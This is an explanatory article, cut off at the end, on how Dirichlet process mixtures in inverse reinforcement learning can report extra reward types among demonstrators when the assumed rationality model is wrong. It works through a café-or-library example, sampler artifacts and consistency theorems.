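# False reward types in Dirichlet process mixtures: how a wrong model of human rationality multiplies the groups found among demonstrators

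## What is a reward type, and how does a Dirichlet process decide how many there are?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS data and patients' preferences about when to have a liver transplant. Demonstrators are the people or agents whose choices the researchers observe.

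Demonstrators often want different things. A Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model that sorts them into groups, each with its own reward function, without the researcher having to set the number of groups in advance. The number it finds depends on the data and on an assumption about how people's choices follow from what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the model can produce groups whose reward functions don't match what any demonstrator wants.

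### From reward to choice

Suppose a man leaves his flat every morning and comes to a corner. The corner is a state with two actions, turning left into a café or turning right and walking one more street to a library. His reward is linear in two features, being in the café and being in the library. It equals w₁ in the café, w₂ in the library and zero in the street. An observer wants to learn the weights w₁ and w₂.

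The library comes one step later, and each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Q is the total discounted reward that follows an action if the agent acts well afterwards. With γ = 0.9, Q(left) = w₁ and Q(right) = 0.9 × w₂.

People don't always take the better option, so the usual model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ). The rationality coefficient β is the inverse of the Boltzmann temperature. At β = 0 the man is equally likely to take either action, and as β grows, the probability that he takes the better one approaches 1. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and β = 2, he turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

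The rationality model is the assumed link from reward to behaviour, and it consists of β, γ, the list of features and the planning rule behind Q. An observer can use this model to infer the reward weights from a record of behaviour. For any candidate weights, the formula gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record given those weights, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior over weights.

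This works for one person but can go badly wrong for a crowd. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) pooled 50 drives on a simulated road, 25 by an aggressive driver, who cuts in front of other cars, and 25 by an evasive one, who keeps away from them. A single reward function fitted to all 50 produced a driver who was neither aggressive nor evasive, and the demonstrations had a likelihood of around 10⁻¹¹ under it. With two reward functions, the likelihood was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The program had not been told to look for two. When Rajasekaran and colleagues did fix the number at two in advance, it often put all the drives into one group.

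### The Chinese restaurant rule

Each group in a mixture is a reward type, and everything assigned to it shares one reward function. The clustering unit, which is what the mixture assigns to groups, may be a single trajectory (one recorded sequence of states and actions) or all the data of one demonstrator. If the units are trajectories, one person can belong to different types on different days. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Michini and How split up the observations themselves so that a simple reward could explain each piece.

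The Dirichlet process supplies the prior over groupings. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, derives it from an ordinary mixture with K components by letting K go to infinity. In the limit, the calculation no longer needs the infinite list of components, only a rule for assigning each unit to a type. Given the types of the other n − 1 units, a unit has prior probability n_k/(n − 1 + α) of joining an existing type, where n_k is the number of other units in that type, and α/(n − 1 + α) of opening a new one. Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant rule, after a customer who tends to sit at crowded tables but sometimes takes an empty one.

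A larger concentration α makes new types more likely. Two units share a type with prior probability 1/(1 + α). Summing each unit's probability of starting a new type over twenty units gives an expected 3.6 types when α = 1 and 8.5 when α = 5, before any data are observed. The prior therefore strongly favors some numbers of types over others, although it is often described as leaving the number to the data.

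The weight for joining an existing type is the type's size times the likelihood of the unit's record under that type's reward. The weight for opening a new type is α times the likelihood averaged over the base measure, the prior from which a new type's reward is drawn. This averaging penalizes new types, because most rewards drawn from the base measure explain any given record badly and lower the average.

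In the corner example, suppose the mixture already has two types, with β = 2 throughout. Twelve people belong to a café type (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), whose members turn left with probability 0.88. Seven belong to a library type (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), whose members turn right with probability 0.86. A twentieth person arrives with ten recorded mornings, with six at the café and four at the library. Let α = 1, and let the base measure make every probability of turning left between 0 and 1 equally likely, which keeps the arithmetic easy to check. The average likelihood of the record under a new type is then 6! × 4!/11!, or 1/2310.

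| Option | Size or α | Likelihood of the ten mornings | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café type | 12 | 9.43 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.13 × 10⁻³ | 0.71 |
| Library type | 7 | 4.42 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.09 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| New type | 1 | 4.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.27 |

Although a new type fits the newcomer's record more than four times as well as the café type does, the newcomer still probably joins the café type, because that type already has many members. Raising α to 3 gives the new type a probability of 0.53. If α stays at 1 but the record covers twenty mornings, with twelve visits to cafés and eight to libraries, the new type's probability rises to 0.78, because a longer record counts more heavily against a type that fits poorly.

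In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) ran their algorithms on a simulated grid with three true reward functions. The algorithms found more types as α rose, and the learned rewards were best with α between 0.5 and 1.

A computer program called a sampler goes through all the units repeatedly, reassigning each by a version of this rule and adjusting each type's reward to suit its current members. One pass through the data is called a sweep. After enough sweeps, the groupings that the sampler produces should follow the posterior distribution, and each grouping determines the number of types.

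### The model of Choi and Kim

Two teams combined these pieces to model rewards in 2012. Michini and How's mixture groups single observations. Choi and Kim's, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, groups whole trajectories. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still cites Choi and Kim for this combination. In their model, each trajectory has one reward function, linear in features, and the base measure draws each weight independently, for instance from a normal distribution. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product over time steps of the exp(βQ) choice probabilities. Choi and Kim write η for β and call it a confidence parameter.

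Averaging the likelihood over the base measure is impractical here, because computing the likelihood for each candidate reward requires solving a planning problem. Choi and Kim use a method from Neal that avoids the average. For each trajectory, the sampler proposes a type according to the Chinese restaurant rule, and if the type is new, it draws one reward for it from the base measure. It always accepts the proposal if the new likelihood is higher than the old one, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. The sampler also moves each type's reward toward higher posterior density, with some random noise.

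Their best-known test is a simulated three-lane highway. Two drivers like high speed and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. A third drives slowly and likes to hit other cars. Each driver contributed three trajectories of forty steps, and Choi and Kim repeated the test on ten data sets. The mixture found 3.30 types on average with a uniform base measure and 3.10 with a normal one. The grouping was close to perfect, with F-scores of 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 means full agreement with the true grouping.

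If each data set yielded a whole number of types, the reported standard errors of 0.15 and 0.10 imply that three data sets in ten gave a fourth type under the uniform base measure, and one in ten did under the normal. This excess is small, and each data set has only nine trajectories. It would hardly matter if the set-up were not odd in one respect.

Choi and Kim assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, one that always takes the best action, but score them with a likelihood in which agents make mistakes. An optimal driver corresponds to an infinite β, so any finite value is wrong for such a driver. We can't tell whether this mismatch produced the occasional fourth type, because the paper gives no value for η and does not say whether the simulated drivers followed their optimal policies exactly or drew their actions from the noisy-choice formula. The drivers' lane changes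 sometimes fail, but that noise comes from the road rather than from their choices. The same mismatch appears in Bighashdel and colleagues, who also assume optimal demonstrations and score them with a probabilistic model.

A second test by Choi and Kim is more suggestive. Four players of the video game *Mario Bros*, each with a declared style, gave three trajectories apiece, and the mixture returned five types. It split the player who liked killing enemies into two types. Both had the maximum weight on killing enemies, but their weights on collecting coins were −1.00 and −0.42. When Choi and Kim let a simulated player act on each reward, the two collected almost the same number of coins (7.55 and 7.85), though the one with the −0.42 weight killed fewer enemies (1.90 against 2.80). One of these two types rests on a single trajectory, and we can't tell from the count of five whether the player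 played differently that time.

Mixtures can also find too few types. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, objected to scoring a trajectory step by step, because its probability then depends on how many choice points it passes. They combined a Dirichlet-style clustering with a model that assigns a probability to the whole trajectory. On a simulated robot that sorts onions by two techniques, their method found two types in most runs but only one in a few.

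### Extra types that come from the sampler

Even when the model is right, the count can be too high because the computation has not finished or has a bug. Neal warns that samplers which make small incremental changes can get stuck in local modes, which are groupings more probable than any other grouping one small step away. If such a sampler has split a real group of twenty people into two groups of ten, it has to merge them by moving one person at a time, and the groupings in between may all be improbable.

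Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) illustrate this unusually clearly in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, partly because they publish their failures. They rebuilt Choi and Kim's model with another of Neal's samplers and ran it on a ten-by-ten grid with coloured objects scattered over it. Ten trajectories came from a demonstrator who likes red and avoids blue, and ten from one with the opposite preferences. After 500 sweeps, the mixture had two types, with all twenty trajectories assigned correctly.

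After 300 sweeps, the sampler still had more than the two real types. It had three with α at 1, 3 or 5 and four with α at 7 or 10, so anyone who stopped there would have reported a type of demonstrator that did not exist. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sampler needs more sweeps to get out of an intermediate grouping. That is plausible, but all the 300-sweep runs used one random seed, and at α = 5 their main run reached two types after about 250 sweeps, while the 300-sweep run still had three. The two runs presumably started from different places.

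The parallel version they wrote to save time was even less accurate. It divided the trajectories among several processes, called workers, which updated the rewards of their types separately, and then it merged the results. Two types were merged only if their weights agreed to within one part in a million. Each worker had made small random changes to the weights, so they rarely agreed that closely, and the program counted the same type several times. With sixteen workers it reported 16 to 18 types when there were only two, and the grouping was barely better than chance. Katupilla and Lakshminath rightly call this an engineering problem.

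In both cases the extra types have little or no posterior probability, and they should disappear when someone runs the sampler longer, starts it from several different groupings or repairs the merging step. If the model is at fault, the extra types have high posterior probability, so even a perfect sampler would produce them, and running it longer would only make the result firmer. Telling a sampling fault from a model fault takes deliberate checks. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related difficulty. When a method learns rewards and groups trajectories at the same time, a failure in one task spreads to the other, and it is hard to see which went wrong. They prefer to group trajectories by behaviour first and fit rewards afterwards.

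Katupilla and Lakshminath also added a third demonstrator, who likes black objects, and state that the sampler found the correct number of types in all runs. But they describe a run in which it held three types only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two of them, and the groupings they report match the true ones only moderately. These statements are inconsistent, so the claim about the count is best set aside.

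The other concerns what the types contain. A mixture can get the number of types and the membership of each right while being badly wrong about what the members want. In the successful two-type run, the average distance between true and recovered reward weights, after scaling each set of weights to length one, was 1.355. Two such vectors at right angles are √2, or about 1.414, apart, so the recovered rewards pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. This happened even though the sorting was perfect and the paper describes the relevant features as accurately recovered. The single reward function fitted for comparison did slightly better, at 1.194. The recovered weights were far off partly because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, the default grid contained no blue objects, so no path across it could show how someone values blue.

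### Spurious types

A spurious type is a reward type that appears because the rationality model is wrong and that reflects no difference in what the demonstrators want. The eighteen types from the parallel run are not spurious in this sense, because a computing error produced them.

The twentieth person at the corner shows how a false type can arise. He went to the café six times in ten. If he likes the library nearly as much as the café, a new type is the right answer. But suppose he wants exactly what the café people want and pays less attention in the morning, so that his β is 0.4 instead of 2. The formula then gives him a 0.60 probability of turning left, which matches his choices. A mixture that fixes β at 2 for everyone can't represent his inattention, so it must either leave him in a type that fits him poorly or give him a reward of his own, in which coffee matters less.

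Rajasekaran and colleagues report the closest thing to a documented case. In a further experiment, they moved their aggressive and evasive drivers to a more realistic simulator and steered the cars with a potential field, a rule of thumb in which the goal pulls the car while other cars and the road edges push it away. A car steered this way reacts to the forces currently acting on it and does not plan for reward. They expected two types from the fifty demonstrations and got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two large types were the evasive and aggressive styles. The other three, ten demonstrations in all, matched neither style, and Rajasekaran and colleagues attributed this to how they had generated the data.

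Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. They had also divided the continuous trajectories into cells one car long and one lane wide, which could itself have introduced inconsistencies. The drivers in their earlier grid experiment followed hand-written rules rather than maximising a reward, and the mixture still found only two types. A wrong rationality model therefore does not always produce extra types, at least not with fifty demonstrations. Rajasekaran and colleagues count the result as a success because the odd demonstrations did not contaminate the two main rewards. The result is a success for somebody who wants to copy a driving style, but five is the wrong answer for somebody who wants to know how many kinds of driver there are.

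They also remark that clusters may be a sign that the reward is missing a feature, and that adding it would explain all the demonstrations better. This is a sensible way to read a surprising count, but in practice researchers fix the features, β and γ before they count the types. Choi and Kim take η as given. Katupilla and Lakshminath set β = 5 and γ = 0.95, and varied only α and the step size of their sampler. Neither team reports how changing the rationality model affects the number of types found among the same demonstrators.

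Mathematically, the researcher doesn't have to work in this order. Neal points out that a sampler can infer unknown quantities in the likelihood, such as β, along with the grouping. That would help if the researcher had guessed a wrong value for everybody. It would help less with the man at the corner, because a single β for all twenty people, however well estimated, cannot represent one who is less attentive than the rest.

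## Why does a mixture add components when its likelihood is wrong?

A mixture can make up for a wrong likelihood by adding components. An extra reward type can stand in for something the rationality model leaves out, such as a demonstrator's inattention. The posterior favours the extra type if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for adding another reward function.

### What one more type gains and what it costs

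The penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over the base measure, and in large samples it takes a simple form. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give it for any series of models of growing size, such as mixtures with one type, two types and so on. Suppose there are N clustering units and a mixture with k types has t_k adjustable parameters. The marginal likelihood of k is the probability of the data under k types, averaged over the prior on their parameters. For large N it is close to

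c_k × exp(−N f(k)) × N^(−t_k/2)

where f(k) is the average negative log-likelihood per unit under the best-fitting mixture of k types, and c_k does not depend on N. Taking logarithms and comparing k + 1 types with k gives

log odds for the extra type ≈ Nδ − (m/2) log N

where m is the number of parameters that the extra type adds. The gain per unit, δ, is f(k) − f(k + 1). Its unit is the nat, the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural, and a gain of 0.01 nats means that the extra type makes a typical record about 1% more probable. δ also measures a fall in KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost by using a model distribution in place of the true one. If k types already describe the behaviour exactly, δ is zero and only the penalty is left.

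A new type with d reward weights adds d parameters, plus one for its share of the population. If we ignore the share parameter, the penalty is (d/2) log N. The gain grows in proportion to N, while the penalty grows only with log N, so for any positive δ the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. The table shows how many units this takes.

| Gain per unit, in nats | Units needed with 4 reward weights | Units needed with 16 reward weights |
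|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1,460 | 7,100 |
| 0.001 | 19,800 | 91,400 |

Counting the share as well raises 500 to about 530 and 7,100 to about 7,600.

Rajasekaran and colleagues had only fifty drives. With that many units, a type with sixteen weights would have to gain 0.63 nats per unit. The formula is meant for large samples, so it is only a rough guide here, but it may help to explain why their rule-following drivers on the grid produced no extra types.

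Miller and Dunson show the trade-off in an autoregression, a model that predicts each value in a series from the k values before it. They simulated a series with four true lags and added a small sine wave that no such model can represent exactly. With 100 observations, the penalty dominated, and the marginal likelihood declined steadily as they added lags. With 10,000 observations and a sine wave of the same size, the standard posterior strongly favoured values of k far above four.

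The rule leaves out constants, some of which are large, and the base measure has a considerable effect. If it is uniform and a researcher doubles its range for each of sixteen weights, the prior density at any given reward falls by a factor of 2¹⁶. This lowers the log odds of a new type by about 11 nats and raises the break-even point for δ = 0.01 from 7,100 units to about 8,300. The concentration α matters less. Raising it from 1 to 5 multiplies the prior odds of each further type by five, which adds 1.6 nats to the log odds.

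The penalty in the rule can also be too high. The approximation assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the fit gets worse in every direction away from it. A mixture with more types than it needs breaks this assumption, because a surplus type can be almost empty or duplicate another, and many settings then fit equally well. Statisticians call such models singular. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that when the assumed components have the right shape, the total penalty for all surplus components is at most about (α/2) log N, however many parameters each one has. With α = 1 that is half of log N, compared with 8 log N for one type in the table's right-hand column.

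Ascolani's proof covers components that differ only in location, so it applies to reward types only by analogy. It suggests that the full penalty applies to an extra type with a substantial share of the units and a distinct reward, as a type that repairs a poor fit would have. A nearly empty type can appear much sooner.

### Longer demonstrations make the gain larger

δ is a gain per unit, so it depends on how much behaviour each unit contains. Return to the corner, and suppose that everyone wants what the café people want. Nine people in ten have β = 2 and turn left with probability 0.88. The tenth is as inattentive as the twentieth man and turns left with probability 0.60. The mixture fixes β at 2 for all of them.

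If the observer sees one morning per person, a second type does not improve the fit, because a single type with a suitable reward exactly reproduces the 0.85 chance that a randomly chosen person turns left. With ten mornings per person, a single type predicts that fewer than 1% of people will reach the café five times or fewer, while the true figure is 4%. A second type then raises the log-likelihood by 0.058 nats per person. In this example it adds only two parameters, a turning probability and a share, so the penalty is log N, and the gain exceeds the penalty from about 74 people.

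With a hundred mornings per person, the gain is 1.88 nats, more than thirty times as large. At first the gain grows faster than the number of mornings, because a short record leaves it unclear who belongs to the second type. Once that is clear, each additional morning adds about 0.022 nats.

Choi and Kim's highway trajectories had forty steps. An advantage of 0.0025 nats per step, too small for anyone to notice in a driver's behaviour, adds up to 0.1 nats over such a trajectory. According to the table, that would be enough for the mixture to add a type with sixteen weights once it had about 500 trajectories. Longer demonstrations make both real and false types easier to find. Pooling all of a person's trajectories into one unit lengthens each record, so it has a similar effect when the error in the likelihood is tied to the person.

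### The count can grow without limit

If every additional type improves the fit a little and no finite number makes it perfect, the rule implies that the count never stops rising. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that this happens in a wide class of models. They study finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, a close relative of the Dirichlet process mixture, and assume that the true distribution differs, even slightly, from every finite mixture of the assumed components. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability of each finite number of components goes to zero, so the count keeps rising instead of settling on a number that is too high.

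The proof needs two kinds of assumption. The first is that finite mixtures of the assumed components can get arbitrarily close to the true distribution in KL divergence, and that the prior gives positive probability to the mixtures that come close.

The second concerns the components. Similar parameters must give similar distributions, and two different finite mixtures must never give the same distribution, a property called identifiability. If a component's parameters approach extreme values, its distribution must also become either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily peaked. Cai and colleagues call this last condition "degenerate limits". Normal distributions with unknown means and variances satisfy all these requirements.

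The proof has two steps. The first uses a classical theorem of Schwartz to show that the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one. The second shows that, for any number k, mixtures with at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to it. If the parameters in that sequence stay within bounds, the limit is also a mixture of at most k components, which contradicts the assumption that the true distribution is not a finite mixture. If the parameters of some component become extreme while its weight does not shrink to zero, that component becomes flat or peaked and keeps the mixture from converging to the true distribution. So some neighborhood of the true distribution contains no mixture of at most k components, and the posterior concentrates in that neighborhood.

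The theorem gives no rate, so a researcher with 500 demonstrations can't use it to judge whether the count is already too high. The gain-against-penalty rule is rough but more useful for that. Cai and colleagues also point out that the posterior can look well behaved at any one sample size. It concentrates on one number, then on a larger one as more data arrive. A narrow posterior on the number of types is therefore no evidence that the number is right.

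Capping the number of components in the prior does not solve the problem, because the posterior typically concentrates on the cap. Someone who sets the cap at thirty for convenience would, with enough data, find thirty components.

### Experiments with simulated data and with cells

Cai and colleagues first fitted mixtures of normal distributions to samples of 50 to 10,000 points from a single known group. When the points came from a normal distribution, the posterior settled around one component as the sample grew. When they came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number of components kept rising. With two groups centred at −5 and 5, the model likewise used two components when the groups were normal and a growing number when they were Laplace. The groups were far apart, so difficulty in telling them apart does not explain the extra components.

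Cai and colleagues also tested a much smaller error. They drew 99% of the data from two normal groups centred at 5 and 10, and 1% from a Laplace distribution centred at 0. The number of components still grew with the sample size. They present this as evidence that very slight misspecification is enough to add components, but the result is harder to interpret than that of the single-group test. The Laplace points lie well away from both groups, so they could reasonably count as a small third group. In that case, the third component is arguably correct and only the components beyond it are false.

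The real data were measurements of gene activity. For cells from the cortex and hippocampus of mice, the mixture gave the accepted number of cell types when Cai and colleagues used 100 cells, but more as they increased the sample towards the full 3,008. A set of 203 lung tissue samples showed the same pattern. With only the 100 mouse cells, the researchers would have had good reason to think the method worked.

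The earlier analysis of the mouse data used components in which the measurements vary independently, which is unrealistic for genes. To see how much this mattered, *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) compared independent components with components that allow correlations, using the ten most variable genes. The data have seven known cell types.

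| Prior on the number of types | Most probable count, correlations allowed | Most probable count, independence assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Finite mixture | 8 | 16 |
| Dirichlet process | 8 | 18 |

Changing the likelihood at least doubled the number of components, while changing the prior shifted it by at most two. The more flexible components are surely wrong in some respects too, but using them gave a count within one of the accepted number. More flexible components can therefore delay the growth in the count, although Cai and colleagues' theorem implies that the growth returns unless the components are exactly right.

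### Does the theorem hold for Dirichlet process mixtures?

Cai and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the count also diverges for Dirichlet process mixtures. Two years later, in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) wrote only that a small amount of misspecification would "probably" make the number of clusters diverge. No proof seems to have appeared since, and Ascolani's 2026 results assume that the components have the right shape.

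*On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the closest general result, which does not assume that the data come from a mixture. It shows that, for normal components whose centres have a uniform prior on a bounded interval, the odds of s + 1 clusters against s are at least a constant times α/s. This bound is too weak to show that the posterior diverges, although Chaumeny and colleagues take the paper as showing that it does. Odds that fall in proportion to 1/s are those of a Poisson distribution, which puts nearly all of its probability on moderate numbers. The bound rules out certainty about any one count but allows a stable spread of counts.

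The missing step nevertheless looks short, at least for a fixed α. If N units fall into k types, the Dirichlet process gives the types that have not yet appeared a combined weight that averages α/(N + α), which goes to zero as N grows. The fitted distribution is therefore almost exactly a mixture of k types, and the second step of Cai and colleagues' proof shows that no such mixture comes close to the true distribution. If the posterior concentrates near the true distribution, as in their first step, the probability of k types must go to zero. This argument is a sketch, not a published proof, and it needs the same assumptions about the components as the original theorem.

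### Demonstrations often break the assumptions

Those assumptions suit continuous measurements. Demonstrations are often sequences of discrete choices, and the theorem is harder to extend to them.

Suppose the observer records twenty mornings for each person at the corner. Each type predicts a binomial distribution for the number of café visits, and only that number helps tell the types apart. A mixture of K types has K turning probabilities and K − 1 free shares, or 2K − 1 free numbers, while the distribution of visits, from none to twenty, has only twenty. With at most ten types, different mixtures always predict different distributions. With eleven or more, two different mixtures can make identical predictions, and no number of people would reveal which was correct.

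Eleven types are also enough to reproduce any blend of types. If everyone wants the same thing but attention varies continuously, no two people have quite the same turning probability. With enough people, a finite mixture with a prior on the number of types should then place almost no posterior probability on ten or fewer. Eleven types already fit perfectly, so fifty would fit the data no better. The inferred count is far above the one reward that people share, but it does not grow without bound.

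The same reasoning applies to all trajectories of a fixed length in a world with finitely many states and actions, because the number M of possible trajectories is finite. By Carathéodory's theorem, any blend of types equals a blend of at most M of them. If the reward weights lie in a closed and bounded range, any true behaviour that the mixtures approximate arbitrarily well must itself be a finite mixture. Cai and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply in this setting, because it requires behaviour that mixtures can approximate but that is not a finite mixture.

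The theorem still doesn't apply if the weights are unbounded. As the weights grow, the softmax distribution approaches that of an agent who always takes the best action. This limit is an ordinary distribution over a finite set of trajectories, so the degenerate-limits condition fails.

Miller and Dunson observe that a slight disturbance of the data will usually either increase the smallest number of components needed for an exact fit or make an exact fit impossible with any finite number. The component count diverges only in the second case.

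The ceiling on the number of types may be far beyond any count that a researcher could reach, since forty steps with five actions allow 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, sequences of actions. Below the ceiling, the gain-against-penalty rule still applies, and the number of types can rise throughout the range of feasible sample sizes. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, remove the ceiling, and the theorem may then apply if the other conditions hold.

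True behaviour can also lie outside everything the mixture can approximate, and adding types may then not help. Suppose that everyone at the corner alternates, going to the café one day and the library the next. Every record of twenty mornings then contains ten visits to each. The softmax model is badly wrong because it treats the mornings as independent. But a type that turns left with probability one half gives each of these records a higher likelihood than any other type. Adding a second type therefore doesn't improve the fit, so δ is zero and one type is enough however many people the observer adds.

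A wrong likelihood produces extra types only when a mixture of types can imitate the error. Mixing types makes people differ more from one another than a single type would, so it cannot imitate an error where people differ less. When a mixture can imitate part of the error, the posterior moves towards the closest mixture available. In a finite world with bounded weights, that mixture needs only finitely many types, though perhaps many more than there are real differences in what people want.

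### Extra types when the likelihood is right

A Dirichlet process mixture can find too many clusters even when its components have the right shape. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fitted a mixture of normal components with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. The posterior probability of a single cluster went to zero rather than one.

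The cause is the prior on groupings. If N units all belong to one type, moving one of them into a type of its own gives a grouping with α/(N − 1) times the original's prior probability under the Chinese restaurant rule. Any of the N units could be the one to move, so the N such groupings together have about α times the original's prior probability. According to *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023), the likelihoods with and without the singleton are also of the same order. The odds of two types against one therefore do not vanish as N grows.

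Miller and Harrison extended the result in 2014 to many other component distributions. As Yang and colleagues restate the theorem, the probability of the true count stays below one in the limit, and components can be discrete if some outcome has positive probability under every parameter value. Softmax choices meet this condition because they never give an action zero probability. Reward mixtures with a fixed α should therefore have this fault whenever their true count is well defined.

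The resulting types are small. Ascolani proves that, for components that differ in location, the number of clusters grows like log N, while the proportion of observations outside the K largest clusters vanishes, where K is the true number of components. A wrong likelihood can instead produce an extra type whose share of the population does not shrink. In the corner example, the inattentive tenth would remain a tenth however many people the observer added. Rajasekaran and colleagues found three odd groups of drives. The prior alone could easily account for the one with a single member, but it is a less convincing explanation for those with four and five.

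Ascolani and colleagues prove that giving α a prior, so that the data inform its value, can restore the correct number of clusters. As N grows, the posterior for α moves towards zero, and the prior odds of a further cluster fall roughly as 1/log N instead of staying constant. Their general theorem covers components with bounded support, centred far enough apart that they do not overlap, and requires a prior on α that puts little weight on large values.

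Reward types do not satisfy the first of these conditions. A softmax model gives every trajectory a nonzero probability under every reward, so the types always overlap. A prior on α may still help in practice, but this proof does not show that it will.

Ascolani and colleagues also require components of exactly the right shape, except in one case, where every observation is the same number but the model assumes normally distributed scatter. With a suitable prior on α, the posterior still correctly settles on one cluster. Like the choices of the people who alternate between café and library, these data vary less than the model predicts, so extra components would not improve the fit.

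Another remedy is to merge small clusters after the sampler has run. Guha and colleagues proposed a procedure that consistently recovers the number of clusters for Dirichlet process mixtures, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends it to related priors. According to Chaumeny and colleagues, using the procedure requires knowing how fast the posterior converges in the particular model, and Guha and colleagues give that rate only for normal mixtures. Anyone using a reward mixture would have to work out the rate first.

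Chaumeny and colleagues also asked how much the Dirichlet process fault matters in samples of ordinary size. They simulated fifty data sets of 10,000 points each from four normal groups, the smallest of which held 1% of the data. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to find more than four clusters even with an exponential prior on α, and the extra clusters were mostly small. But researchers usually report one representative grouping instead of the whole posterior, and the better methods for choosing that grouping removed the extra clusters. Two of these methods gave four clusters in all fifty data sets.

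The same methods failed when the likelihood was wrong. Chaumeny and colleagues refitted the data with components that ignore correlations, although the variables in one of the four groups were correlated. The most consistent method returned seven clusters in most data sets, whether the prior was a Dirichlet process or a finite mixture. In one displayed example, four components covered the correlated group. The extra clusters were large and persistent, so choosing a representative grouping could not remove them.

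Chaumeny and colleagues conjecture that a misspecified mixture tends only to split real groups, which leaves the result interpretable, though they tested only components that were too simple, not components of an entirely different shape. Splitting may be acceptable for cells, since a biologist can recognise two fragments of one cell type and rejoin them. It is more troublesome for rewards, because each fragment gets its own reward function, and the differences between those functions look like differences in what people want.

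## What does a wrong Boltzmann temperature do to the number of types?

A wrong β often makes no difference to the number of types. At the corner, a man with a café weight of 1, a library weight of 0 and β = 2 turns left with probability 0.88. An observer who assumes β = 4 can get the same probability with a café weight of 0.5. The choice formula contains β only in the product βQ, and halving every reward weight halves Q because the best plan stays the same. If the observer assumes the same wrong β for everybody, all the inferred weights are wrong by the same factor. Every type keeps its members and its predictions, so the number of types doesn't change.

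### When the weights cannot absorb the error

This only works if the mixture can use the rescaled weights. Suppose a researcher restricts every weight to the range from −1 to 1 and assumes β = 0.5 for the man at the corner. His café weight would have to be 4, which is outside the range. Such limits can matter in practice. In Choi and Kim's *Mario Bros* test, both types of the player who liked killing enemies had the maximum weight on killing enemies, so the sampler could not raise it further.

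Even a base measure without limits can make the rescaled weights improbable. If the assumed β is a fifth of the true one, a weight of 1 has to become 5. Under the standard normal base measure that Katupilla and Lakshminath use, the log prior density is 12 nats lower at 5 than at 1. A lower β also lets a wider range of weights fit the data, which offsets 1.6 nats of this. Each new type therefore incurs a penalty of 10.4 nats for every such weight, however many members the type has. This penalty can keep a real type from appearing in a small sample but hardly matters in a large one.

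Overestimating β can also keep the number of types low. With a uniform base measure, doubling the assumed β has the same effect as doubling the range of every weight, which makes each new type less probable.

Rescaling can also fail because of the planning rule. Some planners, called "soft", value a state by the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all its actions rather than by its best action, which gives a higher value to states with several good actions. Suppose a walker can enter an alley with one exit or a square with four, and all rewards are zero. The alley's soft value is log 1, or 0, and the square's is log 4, or 1.39. With γ = 0.9, the square's Q is higher by 1.25, so the walker enters it with probability 0.78 if β = 1 and 0.998 if β = 5.

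All the reward weights in this example are zero, so rescaling them changes nothing. An observer who assumes β = 5 for walkers with β = 1 can match their behaviour only by assigning them a reward of about −1 for entering a square, even though they don't dislike squares. If the list of features doesn't distinguish squares from alleys, the observer can't make even that correction.

Rescaling the weights can fully compensate for a wrong β if the planner uses the same β as the choice rule, with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) as the soft value. Behaviour then depends only on β times the weights. Katupilla and Lakshminath compute Q by soft value iteration and then apply β = 5. If their planning step has its own fixed temperature, changing the weights cannot fully compensate for a wrong β.

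### What Skalse and Abate prove

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the rescaling argument a precise form. They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Let f be the model that the researcher assumes and g the one that actually produces the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

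- f and g are different models.
- For every policy that g can produce, some reward makes f produce it as well.
- If f produces the same policy from two rewards, the two rewards are equivalent.
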